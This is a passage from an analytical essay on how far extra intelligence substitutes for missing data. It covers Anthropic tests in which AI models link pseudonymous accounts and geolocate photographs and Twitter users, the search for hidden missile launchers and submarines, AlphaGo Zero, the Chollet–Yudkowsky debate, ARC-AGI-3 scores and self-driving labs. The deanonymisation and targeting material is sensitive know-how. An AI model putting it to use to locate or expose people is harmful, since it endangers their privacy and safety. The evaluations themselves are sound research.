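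This is persuasive, but hindsight makes the signs look clearer than they were. To judge how informative they were, we would need to know how many other plans and warnings came to nothing. The analyst had also drawn the right conclusion already, and a more capable one might not have changed the outcome if the people in charge had dismissed her too.

### What models can infer from photographs and posts

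Researchers can directly measure the gain from analysis by giving several models the same data about people's whereabouts and comparing their answers. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) describes three such tests. Anthropic compared its own Claude models with open-weight models from Chinese developers, which anyone can download and run.

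In one test, the models had to decide which accounts on different social networks belonged to the same person. Anthropic used a model to generate 200 such tasks, set in two fictional protest movements, and scored the answers by a measure that penalises both false links and missed ones. It deliberately left the evidence in the made-up posts incomplete, so even the best possible analyst would make some mistakes. Mythos Preview came closest to the score such an analyst would get. The Chinese model Kimi K3 did about as well on the easier tasks but fell behind when the data were noisier and the invented people hid their identities more carefully.

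A typical task contained about 37,000 words, which would take a person two and a half hours just to read. Mythos Preview finished its assessment in about 11 minutes. Anthropic argues that much of people's protection from this kind of scrutiny comes from the work it requires. The data are often online or for sale, but nobody has had the time to go through them. On this view, the search has been limited by computation for years, and faster analysis would expose people even if they were no more careless than before. The test gives this view only limited support because the posts were, as Anthropic concedes, repetitive and unnatural.

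In another test, models had to say where 6,000 real photographs from Flickr were taken, without using location data or searching the web. Users had noticed this skill in OpenAI's o3. The test meets most of the conditions for measuring it fairly, since it counts failures as well as successes. The photographs were old enough for the models to have seen some of them in training, but Anthropic got similar results with newer ones.

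| Who guessed | Median error | Within 1 km |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 km | 24% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 47 km | 23% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 181 km | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 384 km | 10% |
| Kimi K3 | 385 km | 17% |
| Top 0.01% of GeoGuessr players | 151 km | not reported |
| Good amateur players | 1,714 km | not reported |

The human figures come from GeoGuessr, a game in which people guess locations from street scenes. Those players saw different pictures and could look around, so the comparison with the models is rough. The comparison between models is much more reliable, because they all saw the same photographs. The best model's typical error was a tenth of Sonnet 5's, though it was still more than a kilometre out for three photographs in four. Anthropic attributes the improvement partly to better vision and partly to knowledge of the world. For example, Mythos 5 correctly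 placed a pub in Cape Town, while Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 mistook it for a better-known pub of the same name in New Zealand. Some of the advantage therefore came from other data the model had learned earlier.

The third test used a week of posts by each of 1,697 Twitter users, from a public collection made in 2010. The models had to work out where each user lived. They could search the web, but Anthropic blocked searches that quoted the posts. Anthropic also checked whether the models had memorised the answers by giving them 185 users' pseudonyms without any posts, and found that none of the models had.

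Here the models differed much less. The best had a median error of 20 km and the worst 31 km. Always guessing New York would give a median error of 727 km. At least one model reliably placed 135 of the users, or 8%, within a kilometre of home. Of these, 95 had mentioned something obvious, such as a street or a student residence, and Anthropic attributes another 23 to luck. A model located the remaining 17, or 1% of all users, from subtler clues such as dialect and local events.

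These results suggest that the posts limited the models more than the photographs did. If a user never mentions anything local, even a more capable model has little to work with. Another possible explanation, according to Anthropic, is that its restrictions on searching held the best models back. It expects that models with unrestricted web access could locate people more accurately and might differ more from one another, but it has not tested this.

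The photograph and Twitter tests are weak evidence about submarines and missile launchers, whose crews train to avoid being found. The people in those tests were not trying to hide. Anthropic also acknowledges that its tests mostly represent finding people in large cities, and are less like locating something in near real time on a thinly populated battlefield.

### Submarines and missile launchers

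Countries with nuclear weapons try to deter attack by ensuring that enough of their weapons would survive to strike back. They can bury missiles under concrete, or hide them on submarines and on vehicles that move around the countryside. The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue that technology is making hiding much harder. Satellites, underwater sensors and cheap commercial images now provide more data than any team of analysts could study, but computers can search those data for signs of a launcher or submarine.

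Outside researchers have studied North Korean missile bases using little more than commercial satellite pictures. A base doesn't move, so an analyst can spend months on old pictures of it. But a vehicle that travels at 60 km/h could be anywhere within 5 km of where a satellite saw it five minutes ago, an area of about 80 square kilometres. After an hour, the area is about 11,000 square kilometres, although the roads rule out much of it. Fast analysis therefore matters, because a correct location may be nearly useless an hour later.

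Unlike a parcel in a locker, a launcher also needs passable roads and supplies, and a submarine has to leave port and come back. Their commanders can randomise where they go in between, but like Obscuro they do worse if they include bad choices. Their crews also have habits. CSIS mentions reports that a Russian submarine commander was killed after recording his daily run on a fitness app. The sensors that tracked him were in a consumer product, and the pattern would have been obvious to anyone who looked.

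In the open sea, a submarine's main protection is that its sound is faint compared with the noise around it. Better analysis can bring out a faint, regular sound by combining many recordings. Averaging 100 independent recordings reduces random noise to a tenth of its level in a single recording. But if no microphone is near enough to pick up any trace of the sound, the searcher needs more microphones.

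Critics of Lieber and Press reply that hiders have usually adapted faster than searchers expected, and that no sensor has yet made concealment impossible. Hiders can use decoys, for example. Suppose a sensor finds every vehicle that looks like a launcher, but the hider has put out 20 decoys alongside the real one. A searcher who can examine only five of the 21 vehicles has a 24% chance of examining the launcher. A superintelligence would do no better if the decoys match the launcher in everything the sensor measures. The contest then depends on whether it is cheaper to build another decoy or to examine another vehicle.

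Other countermeasures fool the software that analyzes the pictures. Researchers have printed patterns that make image-recognition software mistake a banana for a toaster, and studies have found that a similar patch on a car's roof can stop software from detecting the car. A person would still see the banana, so the picture still contains the information and a better program might recover it. Such a patch may protect a launcher only until the software improves. Better software could not work out where a launcher is inside a tunnel from satellite pictures, because they contain no information about which part of the tunnel it is in.

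A country that wanted to disarm its rival would also have to find nearly all of the weapons at about the same time. Suppose there are 50 launchers and the searcher has the same independent chance of locating each one:

| Chance of locating each launcher | Average number missed | Chance of locating all 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2.5 | 8% |
| 99% | 0.5 | 61% |
| 99.9% | 0.05 | 95% |

Finding most of the launchers is not enough, since even two or three surviving launchers could destroy cities. But as with plans that have many steps, a small improvement in accuracy can greatly raise the chance of finding every one. The chances of finding each launcher are also probably not independent. If all the launchers follow the same flawed routine, somebody who discovers it may find them all at once.

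Governments do not publish how often they find one another's submarines and launchers, so outsiders can't tell which row of the table is closest to the truth. The rivals may not know either, because a government can't see how many of its launchers the other side has found. If it believes most of them have been found, it may launch its missiles in a crisis before it loses them, even if they were well hidden all along.

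## When computation can replace data

A reasoner that knows the rules of a system can generate its own examples of how the system behaves, and these can sometimes replace observations. But a government could not work out how many of its launchers the other side has found, however much computing it used.

### AlphaGo Zero

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points, and each tries to control more of the board than the other. DeepMind's program AlphaGo was first trained on a large collection of human games. Its 2017 successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games and started with the rules, a neural network with random internal numbers, and a procedure for looking ahead.

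For any position, the network gives a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. At first these are no better than guesses. The look-ahead procedure improves them by trying the moves the network rates highly, then the likely replies, and using the network to evaluate the resulting positions. Suppose the network gives one move a probability of 30% and another 10%, but looking ahead shows that the first loses several stones. The program might then lower the first to 5% and raise the second to 60%.

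The program plays both sides in this way until the game ends and the rules determine the winner. Each position then becomes a training example with two answers to learn: the probabilities after looking ahead, and the winner. Let z be the result (1 for a win, −1 for a loss) and v the network's estimate of it. Let π be the probabilities after looking ahead and p the network's own. Training then reduces

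(z − v)² − Σ π log p

along with a small term that keeps the network's internal numbers from growing too large. The improved network makes the next round of looking ahead more accurate, which in turn produces better examples.

Yudkowsky stressed in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017) that AlphaGo Zero played far better than any human after three days of playing against itself. By then it had played millions of games, whereas a person who played ten games a day for fifty years would play fewer than 200,000. AlphaGo Zero's sample efficiency was therefore poor, but each game required very few resources.

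Go suits self-play unusually well. The game has no hidden information and no element of chance, so a simulated game is as good as a real one. Every game has a clear winner, and a program that plays itself always has an opponent of its own strength. The task is also computation-limited, because the rules determine the best move in every position, but there are about 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions, far too many for any machine to work through. Self-play finds good moves while examining only a tiny fraction of them.

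### What a simulation cannot supply

Because the first player in Go has an advantage, the second player gets extra points, usually 6.5 in Japan and 7.5 in China. Through self-play, a program can learn to play well under either rule, but it can't learn which one a particular tournament uses.

The same is true of physical constants. A simulated apple falls with whatever acceleration the programmer typed in. If she typed 9.8 metres per second squared and the real apple is on the Moon, where the figure is about 1.6, a million simulated falls will all be wrong in the same way.

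A simulation can still show which missing fact is worth measuring. Suppose a simulated bridge survives every plausible wind but collapses at some plausible values of soil strength. The engineer should then test the soil before she buys a better wind gauge.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that shows how far computation gets when part of the input is missing. The experiment used a cellular automaton called rule 30, in which each cell in a row is 0 or 1 and its next value depends only on its current value and those of its two neighbours. A neural network saw a row of 32 cells, some of them hidden, and had to predict the row four steps later. With training, its uncertainty about the result fell to one bit per hidden cell and then stopped falling, so with five cells hidden, 5 bits remained.

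The computing power needed to get that far also grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells, as it would if the network were testing every possible combination of hidden values. The network learned to work out what followed from the visible cells, but it could not work out the hidden values before seeing any of the result.

### Chollet and Yudkowsky in 2017

Chollet wrote *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* nine years before he compared intelligence to a ball that can't get much rounder. An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which AI systems rapidly design ever better successors. Chollet argued that intelligence always depends on a particular body, upbringing and problem, so nobody can increase it indefinitely by improving the brain alone. For example, a clever person 10,000 years ago had few words, no books and little chance to use his talent. Chollet wrote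 that "our environment, not our brain" still limits our intelligence today.

Yudkowsky answered the essay passage by passage. He preferred to discuss what he called capability gain, or how the power of a cognitive system grows as more is invested in it. AI systems that redesign themselves are only one possible source of such gains. AlphaGo Zero had improved very quickly without redesigning itself.

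Chollet had cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no problem-solving method beats chance when its results are averaged over all possible problems. Yudkowsky replied that this average gives full weight to worlds without any order, and we don't live in one. If every sequence of coin tosses were equally likely, 1,000 heads in a row would tell us nothing about the next toss. A reasoner who thinks that the coin may have a bias can use Laplace's rule of succession. After M heads and N tails, it gives

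P(next toss is heads) = (M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

After 150 heads and 75 tails, the rule gives about a 67% chance of heads on the next toss. It works for a coin with any bias, but it misses other patterns. If the tosses repeat heads, tails, tails, the rule's estimate approaches a one-third chance of heads, which leaves about 0.92 bits of uncertainty per toss. A person who spots the pattern has almost no uncertainty. Solomonoff induction would find any pattern that a short program can produce. Each of these methods works in a wider range of orderly worlds than the one before, and none does much worse than guessing in a world without order.

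This is a good answer to the theorem, but it doesn't show that a reasoner can infer any particular missing fact. The two flats that shared an electricity meter were also in an orderly world, yet nobody could tell from the readings how much each flat used. Yudkowsky accepts that a general learner needs some experience of each new problem, but he objects to concluding from this that it needs enough to slow things down a lot. Concluding that it needs very little would also require evidence.

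He also asked why Chollet's argument doesn't rule out the gap between humans and chimpanzees. Chimpanzees depend on their environment as much as we do, yet none has built a rocket. This is strong evidence that a better brain can matter enormously, but weaker evidence about cognitive advantage in the sense used here, where both reasoners have the same data. People reached the Moon using centuries of measurements that no chimpanzee had made. The comparison mainly supports the view that a capable agent gets the data it lacks, and Chollet could reply that gathering those data took a whole civilisation a very long time.

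Another of Yudkowsky's examples has the same ambiguity. Somebody in 1517 who saw the design of an air conditioner could not have told that it would cool a house, because nobody yet knew how a gas's temperature changes with its pressure. Yudkowsky uses the example to show how a more capable agent's plans might look to us. But the person in 1517 lacked a law of nature that later investigators established by experiment.

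Yudkowsky's best evidence was AlphaGo Zero. Even the most talented person could not reinvent the whole art of Go alone and then beat the masters, but AlphaGo Zero did so in three days. We therefore can't infer the limits of intelligence from the best that people have achieved. Yudkowsky remarked that human civilisation had also taught itself by "a certain sort of self-play", and he saw no strong reason why a more general system could not overtake people in the same way at reasoning and science.

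The comparison with civilisation leaves out where the results came from. AlphaGo Zero could apply the rules of Go itself to determine who had won. People trying out a medicine or a bridge had to wait to see whether it worked. In mathematics, a machine could probably repeat AlphaGo Zero's success, because a computer can check a proof, but nobody can write down all the rules of the human body for a machine to practise medicine on.

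Yudkowsky did allow for delays of this kind. He imagined AI researchers whose brains ran 1,000 times faster, with access to computers but not to new experiments in physics or biology. Their progress might speed up by a factor of only 50, he suggested, because they would have to wait for their programs to run. If w is the share of the present working time that faster thinking can't shorten, then

speed-up = 1 / (w + (1 − w) / 1,000)

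A factor of 50 means that w, the share of time spent waiting, is about 2%. If researchers spend half their time waiting, for example for cells to grow, thinking 1,000 times faster only doubles their speed. Chollet's claim that the environment is the bottleneck is false for Go, because the whole environment fits inside the computer, but it is much more plausible where w is large.

### Information that a limited reasoner can use

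AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go at a superhuman level from little more than the rules. This may seem to contradict the data-processing inequality, the result that processing adds no information. Finzi and colleagues raise the same puzzle about AlphaZero, a later program that also taught itself chess. The rules and learning method are simple to describe, but the trained network contains megabytes of information about openings, tactics and the value of pieces.

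There is no contradiction, because Shannon's measures in effect assume a reasoner with unlimited computing power. Such a reasoner could work out perfect play from the rules, so self-play would add nothing. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, proposed a measure for everyone else. Let V be the set of prediction methods that a reasoner is able to use, such as all those that finish within an hour on its computer. H_V(Y | X) is the average surprise that remains when the best of these methods predicts Y from X, where surprise is −log₂ of the probability given to the right answer. The V-information is the amount by which knowing X reduces the surprise:

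I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

If V contains every possible method, this is ordinary mutual information.

A pseudorandom generator shows how much the two measures can differ. This short program expands a random starting number, called the seed, into a much longer sequence that looks random. Suppose the seed has 50 bits and the sequence has a million. A reasoner who knows the program but not the seed sees the first 100 bits and has an hour to predict the next one.

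Those 100 bits almost certainly fit only one seed, so with unlimited computing power the reasoner could predict the rest of the sequence perfectly. But if it can test only a million seeds a second, its chance of finding the right one within the hour is about one in 300,000. With a good generator, there is no shortcut to testing seeds, so the reasoner can predict the next bit hardly better than by guessing.

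| What the reasoner knows | Shannon information about the next bit | V-information, with one hour |
|---|---|---|
| The first 100 bits | 1 bit | almost 0 |
| The seed | 1 bit | 1 bit |

A machine that tests a billion seeds a second would find the seed from the same 100 bits in 6.5 days on average. The slower reasoner would need years, so it could get the seed that soon only if somebody told it. The faster machine's computation therefore literally replaces data.

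The slower reasoner also can't tell whether more computation would help. If the 100 bits had come from real coin tosses, no machine could predict the next one, but the slower reasoner couldn't distinguish that sequence from the one it has.

V-information also differs from mutual information in that it need not be the same in both directions. Multiplying two large primes is easy, but recovering them from their product may be impossible in practice. Xu and colleagues point out that cryptography relies on tasks of this kind. An intercepted message may contain, in Shannon's sense, all the information about the enemy's plans and still be useless until someone decrypts it.

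V-information applies to a particular target, such as the next bit. Finzi and colleagues wanted to measure how much a limited reasoner can learn from a body of data in general, and proposed a quantity called epiplexity. They look for the program that runs within a time limit and minimises

length of the program + average number of bits still needed to specify the data

The length of the best program is the epiplexity, which measures the structure the reasoner can learn. The second term measures what still looks random to it. The million-bit sequence has only 50 bits of Shannon entropy, but to a reasoner who can't search the seeds, it looks like nearly a million random bits and has an epiplexity close to zero. Finzi and colleagues prove a general version of this for secure generators, which are widely believed, but not proven, to exist.

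Computation can also produce data that models can learn a lot from. Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps under three different rules. The rules are equally short, since each only gives a cell's next value for the eight possible combinations of the cell and its neighbours. Under rule 15, the models soon predicted the result perfectly. Under rule 30, they made no progress. Under rule 54, they kept improving slowly as they discovered more structure. Self-generated data are useful only in cases like rule 54, and Go must be one, since AlphaGo Zero kept improving for days.

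A reasoner with less computing power may have to learn more. In another experiment with rule 54, models with enough computing power worked through the steps one by one, which required only the short rule. Weaker models had to learn shortcuts, such as which patterns travel along the row and what happens when they collide. Similarly, a Go player with unlimited computing power needs only the rules, while a limited one has to learn openings and common shapes.

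Even rearranging old data can help. Finzi and colleagues trained models on records of chess games, placing the final position either before or after the moves. The models that saw the position first had a harder task, because they had to work out how the game had reached it. They later judged more accurately which side was ahead, but were no better at choosing the best move in chess puzzles. This mixed result fits the researchers' warning that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee useful knowledge. Their two methods of estimating epiplexity also typically give values that differ several-fold.

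### ARC-AGI-3

AlphaGo Zero knew the rules from the start. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, released a test of how quickly AI systems learn rules they haven't been told. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the test's 135 small games, each with several levels. The player sees a grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys or select a cell, but isn't told what the controls do or how to win. The designers avoided words, numbers and familiar objects so that general knowledge would help as little as possible.

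Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept only games that at least two of them had completed at the first attempt. For each level, they took the median number of actions among the people who finished it. If that number is h and an AI system takes a actions, it scores

(h / a)²

up to a cap slightly above 100%. A system that needs twice as many actions as the median person therefore scores 25%. The test stops a system that has used five times as many, when it could score only 4% anyway. Later levels count for more than early ones.

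The score counts only actions in the game, so a system can think for as long as it likes between them. The score therefore mostly measures how few observations a system needs when it has plenty of computing power.

When ARC-AGI-3 was released, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the best model's score as 0.37%, a figure from before the ARC Prize Foundation changed its scoring. A few months later, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, about 18 times the 0.43% that Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* reports for its predecessor. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

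These scores come from a set-up meant to treat all models alike, in which a model carries forward only the notes it writes for itself. OpenAI argued in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that this restriction had held its models back. Its own set-up retains the model's reasoning between actions and summarises old material when the record gets too long.

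| Model | Same set-up for all | With the developer's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% (OpenAI's own test) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, wrongly compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. The two columns still show that memory matters a great deal. With OpenAI's features, Astra scored 96.7% even at the lowest reasoning setting, well above its best result without them. Some of what had looked like slow learning was therefore probably forgetting. The models had made the necessary observations but kept losing the conclusions they drew from them. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet accepted such features as fair if they were built for general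 use and available to every customer.

With the memory features, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and on average it needed about half as many. The foundation had expected people to keep their lead on this measure. Astra's advantage in learning may be more than twofold, because even a player who understands the game has to make some moves. Suppose a level takes at least 20 actions, and a person uses 50 and the model 25. The person then spent 30 actions learning the rules, and the model spent five. However, the median came from a small group of ordinary people, and the best of them would have been harder to beat.

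The model replaced observations with expensive computation. In the common set-up, Astra's best run cost $26,098 for 55 games, or about $475 a game. The foundation paid people about $13 for each game they tried, plus $5 for each game they solved.

Some of Astra's methods resemble AlphaGo Zero's, except that Astra first had to discover the rules. In a separate test that let it write and run programs, Astra faced a maze with guards and moving patrols. It wrote a program to find routes, added the combat rules and the patrols' movements as it learned them, and checked its predictions against what happened in the game. Once its model of the game was accurate, Astra could test a plan in the model without using any actions in the game.

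High scores may also reflect practice. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the test's format had become public, so it could have trained the model on similar puzzles. On a private set of puzzle games, Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 by much less, and it did worse on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. This doesn't prove that Anthropic trained for the test, but if a model has already played thousands of similar games, some of its apparent speed comes from that earlier data.

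ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has general intelligence, and stresses that its games have fixed rules and definite goals. The same action in the same situation always has the same result, so a player can learn what a button does by pressing it once. If a button worked only 60% of the time, a player would need about 100 presses to distinguish that rate from 50% by two standard errors.

A wrong move in these games also does no harm outside the game, and the player can restart the level, whereas a chemist who tries the wrong reaction may lose a week and some expensive material. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* describes a November 2026 test in which nine models controlled a simulated robot. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra came first, but no model got any laundry into the washing machine. The test measures control of a body as well as learning, so its scores are hard to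 compare with those on ARC-AGI-3. In a separate trial, the researchers told the models that a dish was fragile, and seven of the nine broke it at least once. The dish was also simulated, so each attempt could start with an unbroken one.

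## Collecting the missing data: experiments and how fast they can go

Unlike a simulation, which contains only what people have put into it, a real experiment can supply a fact that nobody knew. A capable agent can choose which experiments to run, so it has some control over which data it lacks. How much this helps depends on how many experiments it needs and how long each one takes.

### Choosing the next measurement

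The engineer with 1,024 sites needed about 512 tests on average when she checked them one at a time, and ten when each test covered half of the remaining sites. She could have compared the two methods beforehand by calculating each test's expected information gain, the average amount by which its result would reduce her uncertainty.

A test of one site gives only about 0.011 bits on average, because it nearly always rules out just that site. A test of 256 sites gives 0.81 bits on average, and a test of 512 always gives 1 bit.

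Expected information gain is the mutual information between the answer and the result. Mutual information is symmetrical, so she can also calculate the gain as her current uncertainty about the result minus the uncertainty she would still have if she knew the answer. The best experiments have results that are hard to predict only because she doesn't know the answer. A broken instrument's random readings are also hard to predict, but knowing the answer would not make them easier to predict, so their expected gain is zero.

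Experiments also differ in price and danger. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) gives a rule for laboratories that takes this into account, which is to pick the experiment with the highest value of

expected usefulness + η × information gain − λ × cost − κ × risk

The weights η, λ and κ set how much each consideration matters. After each result, the laboratory updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule and chooses the next experiment. Suppose a test that gives the engineer one bit costs £500 and a cruder test that gives half a bit costs £100. She should use the crude one, because ten bits would cost her about £2,000 instead of £5,000. Usefulness has its own term because information that changes no decision is worth nothing. For example, the doctor's blood marker is no use if she would prescribe antibiotics anyway.

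The calculation covers only the answers that the reasoner has thought of. If the real fault is in the power supply, the engineer's ten tests will lead her to a site with no fault. She would have calculated an expected gain of zero from checking the power supply, because she had assigned no probability to a fault there. A more capable reasoner might have considered it.

### Five limits on the returns to intelligence

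Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) asking about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much being smarter helps with a given task and how soon. More intelligence may not help a project that is short of something else, just as more pilots don't help an air force that has run out of planes.

He lists five things that could hold back even a very intelligent agent. Processes in the outside world take time, and cells need days to grow however fast the experimenter thinks. Data may be lacking, as in particle physics, where there are too few measurements to choose between the many theories. Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict much further ahead than people already can. Laws and habits slow things down, and a well-behaved AI would respect many of them. Finally, physics sets absolute limits, such as the speed of light.

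Amodei thinks that intelligence can loosen most of these limits over time. An AI could design a bigger particle accelerator, or find a way to learn from cells in a dish what now requires live animals. He expects AI to design and direct experiments, and objects to the common view of it as a tool that only analyses the data biologists give it. His main example is CRISPR, a gene-editing method derived from a bacterial immune system. Biologists had known of that system since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise they could use it for general gene editing. The delay suggests that an idea was missing, although researchers also needed experiments to find out how the bacterial system worked.

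Better ideas can also reduce the data a project needs. More effective drugs, for example, can be tested on fewer patients, and Amodei argues that clinical trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. Suppose half of all patients recover without treatment. A trial needs about 9,800 patients in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting, by the usual statistical standard, a drug that raises the recovery rate to 52%. If the drug raises it to 70%, about 90 in each group are enough. But a drug against ageing may take decades to show its effect, even in a smaller trial.

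Amodei guesses that powerful AI could make biology progress at least ten times as fast, so that 50 to 100 years of progress would take five to ten years. He is very sceptical that a century of progress could happen in one year, because experiments take time and researchers have to repeat and improve them. His company builds such systems, but his guesses are specific enough to show what the disagreement is about.

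### Instant thinking and fewer experiments

Take a project in which thinking takes 20% of the time and experiments take 80%. If thinking becomes s times as fast and the project needs only a share r of the original experiments, then

speed-up = 1 / (0.2/s + 0.8r)

Instant thinking removes the first term. If the project still needs every experiment, it finishes only 1.25 times as fast. If better design also cuts the number of experiments to a fifth, it finishes 6.25 times as fast.

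| Experiments still needed | Speed-up with instant thinking |
|---|---|
| All | 1.25 |
| Half | 2.5 |
| One fifth | 6.25 |
| One twentieth | 25 |
| One hundredth | 125 |

People who think intelligence helps little in experimental science tend to be thinking of the first row of the table, while those who think it helps a lot are thinking of one of the lower rows. They disagree largely about how far down the table a better reasoner can get.

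A reasoner can also save time by running experiments at the same time. Suppose the engineer has ten instruments and numbers the sites in binary, from 0000000000 to 1111111111. The first instrument tests all the sites whose first digit is 1, the second tests all those whose second digit is 1, and so on. The ten results give the digits of the faulty site's number. If each test takes a day, running all ten at once takes one day instead of ten.

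This works because she can plan all ten tests before seeing any result. A chemist who has to see how one compound behaves before deciding which to make next can't do the same. If her project needs ten rounds and the cells in each take two weeks to grow, it will last at least 20 weeks, however many laboratories help. Amodei thinks most major discoveries in biology don't depend on one another, so AI systems could pursue many at once. That would speed up the field without shortening the longest projects.

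### Experiments saved in automated laboratories

In a self-driving laboratory, machines carry out the experiments and an algorithm uses the results so far to choose the next one. Adesiji, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs*, reviewed how many experiments this saves. They measure it by

acceleration factor = experiments the reference method needs / experiments the algorithm needs

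The median factor in the studies they reviewed was 6. Combined with instant thinking, a sixfold saving would make the project described above 7.5 times as fast. The factor tended to be higher with more quantities to vary, and some results were far above the median. In one simulated search for a way to make palladium films, an algorithm did as well in 100 steps as random choice did in 10,000.

But random choice was also the most common reference method, and it is easy to beat. Somebody choosing at random needs about 69 experiments for an even chance of hitting one of the best 1% of recipes, because 0.99⁶⁹ is about one half. A sixfold saving would reduce this to about 12. A good chemist doesn't choose at random, though. If she would have needed 24 experiments, the algorithm only halves the number, and the project becomes 2.5 times as fast. The most common kind of comparison also replayed old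 data instead of running new experiments.

*A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares Claude Opus 5 with a stronger baseline than chance, Bayesian optimization, a standard method that fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to pick the next experiment. A robot mixed red, yellow and blue dye with water to match a target defined by how much light it absorbed at three wavelengths. Bayesian optimization chose the mixtures in three runs, and Claude chose them in three others. The researchers called the quantities only x and y, so Claude couldn't use what it knew about colours.

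| Target | Mixtures needed, Bayesian optimization | Mixtures needed, Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 10 |
| 2 | 34 | 23 |
| 3 | no match in 48 | 11 |

Claude always began with an equal mixture of the four liquids and then tried each liquid by itself. This isolates one variable at a time, as Cavendish had to do with gravity. Claude then wrote programs to fit formulas to the results. Bayesian optimization chose its first 12 mixtures at random, so part of Claude's lead may come from a better start. Each method had only one run per target, so luck may also have contributed.

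Each mixture took about five minutes, whichever method had chosen it. On the third target, Claude concluded that only measurement noise separated its best mixture from a perfect match. It then simulated different ways of sampling to try to improve the result slightly, but the task was by then observation-limited and the error did not fall.

Language models may save more when the goal is to find an explanation. *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026) describes a system that picks experiments for which its competing hypotheses predict different results. In benchmark tests on physical laws, chemical reaction rates and gene regulation, the strongest rival methods that also chose their own experiments needed 2.3 to 4.6 times as many experiments to match its performance. Language models without this procedure needed 5 to 14 times as many. These results suggest that choosing experiments well is a separate skill,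 since language models alone were worse at it.

The savings look larger when measured in weeks instead of experiments. *The convergent laboratory* (2026) reports that a self-driving laboratory found a record-performing catalyst in five weeks, against an estimated 60 weeks by conventional methods. The twelvefold gain depends on that estimate, and it combines the effects of faster equipment and better choices of experiments. Those choices were not all due to the AI, because human experts edited the algorithm's model to add what they knew about the chemistry.

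In most of these studies, people had already decided what to vary and what to measure. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) stresses that even in laboratories run by language models, people set the goal and supply the tools, and expert judgement is still needed to tell whether a procedure makes scientific sense. The savings are therefore good evidence about searches through a known set of recipes, but weaker evidence about projects in which nobody knows what to look for. In those projects, a better reasoner might save far more or hardly anything. Mistakes are also more serious than in a simulation. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that a wrong command to a real laboratory can damage equipment or waste scarce materials.

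### Jones's model of research bottlenecks

The economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, took up Amodei's question about the returns to intelligence and built a model to answer it. He treats research as a set of tasks, some for people and some for machines, and assumes that

rate of progress ∝ [average of (output of each task)^θ]^(1/θ)

The number θ sets how badly a slow task holds back the rest. If θ is 1, this is an ordinary average. If θ is −1, it is the harmonic mean, in which the slowest tasks matter most. Suppose two equally important tasks each have an output of 1, and one then improves without limit. The ordinary average also grows without limit, but the harmonic mean never reaches 2.

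Jones assumes for his main examples that θ is −1 and that machines account for a third of research spending. If the machines became infinitely good at their present tasks, those tasks would no longer slow research down, and progress would be 1.5 times as fast. The money previously spent on machines could then pay for 50% more human work, which would speed progress up by another factor of 1.5, to 2.25 times the original rate. If AI could do only half of the machines' tasks, and equipment such as telescopes and centrifuges stayed the same, progress would be 1.44 times as fast.

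The project in which thinking takes 20% of the time would, by the same calculation, become 1.56 times as fast instead of 1.25 times if thinking also took 20% of the budget and the savings paid for more experiments.

Progress speeds up much more if AI also takes over tasks that people do now:

| Share of human research tasks that AI takes over | Greatest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| None | 2.25 |
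| 25% | 4 |
| 50% | 9 |
| 90% | 225 |

Even these figures assume that every machine task becomes infinitely productive, including tasks done by instruments such as telescopes. Jones concludes that the range of tasks AI can do matters more than how well it does a few of them. He expects enormous gains in pure mathematics and software design, where nearly all the work is thinking, and perhaps modest ones in drug development and particle physics.

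The results depend heavily on θ. Jones cites his earlier work with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which estimated a value of about −1 for the median field, but that estimate came from differences between people on research teams, not between machines. He also notes that a computer can do in a minute a statistical calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economists' understanding has not advanced nearly as fast. This is good evidence that research has bottlenecks. But a more capable reasoner might be able to tell an economist which data to collect, which faster arithmetic does not do.

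Jones's model can represent an AI that makes four fifths of the experiments unnecessary by treating the remaining experiments as five times as productive. It can't predict whether AI will do this, because its users must decide beforehand which tasks intelligence can improve, and that is the point in dispute.

### Knowledge built up over generations

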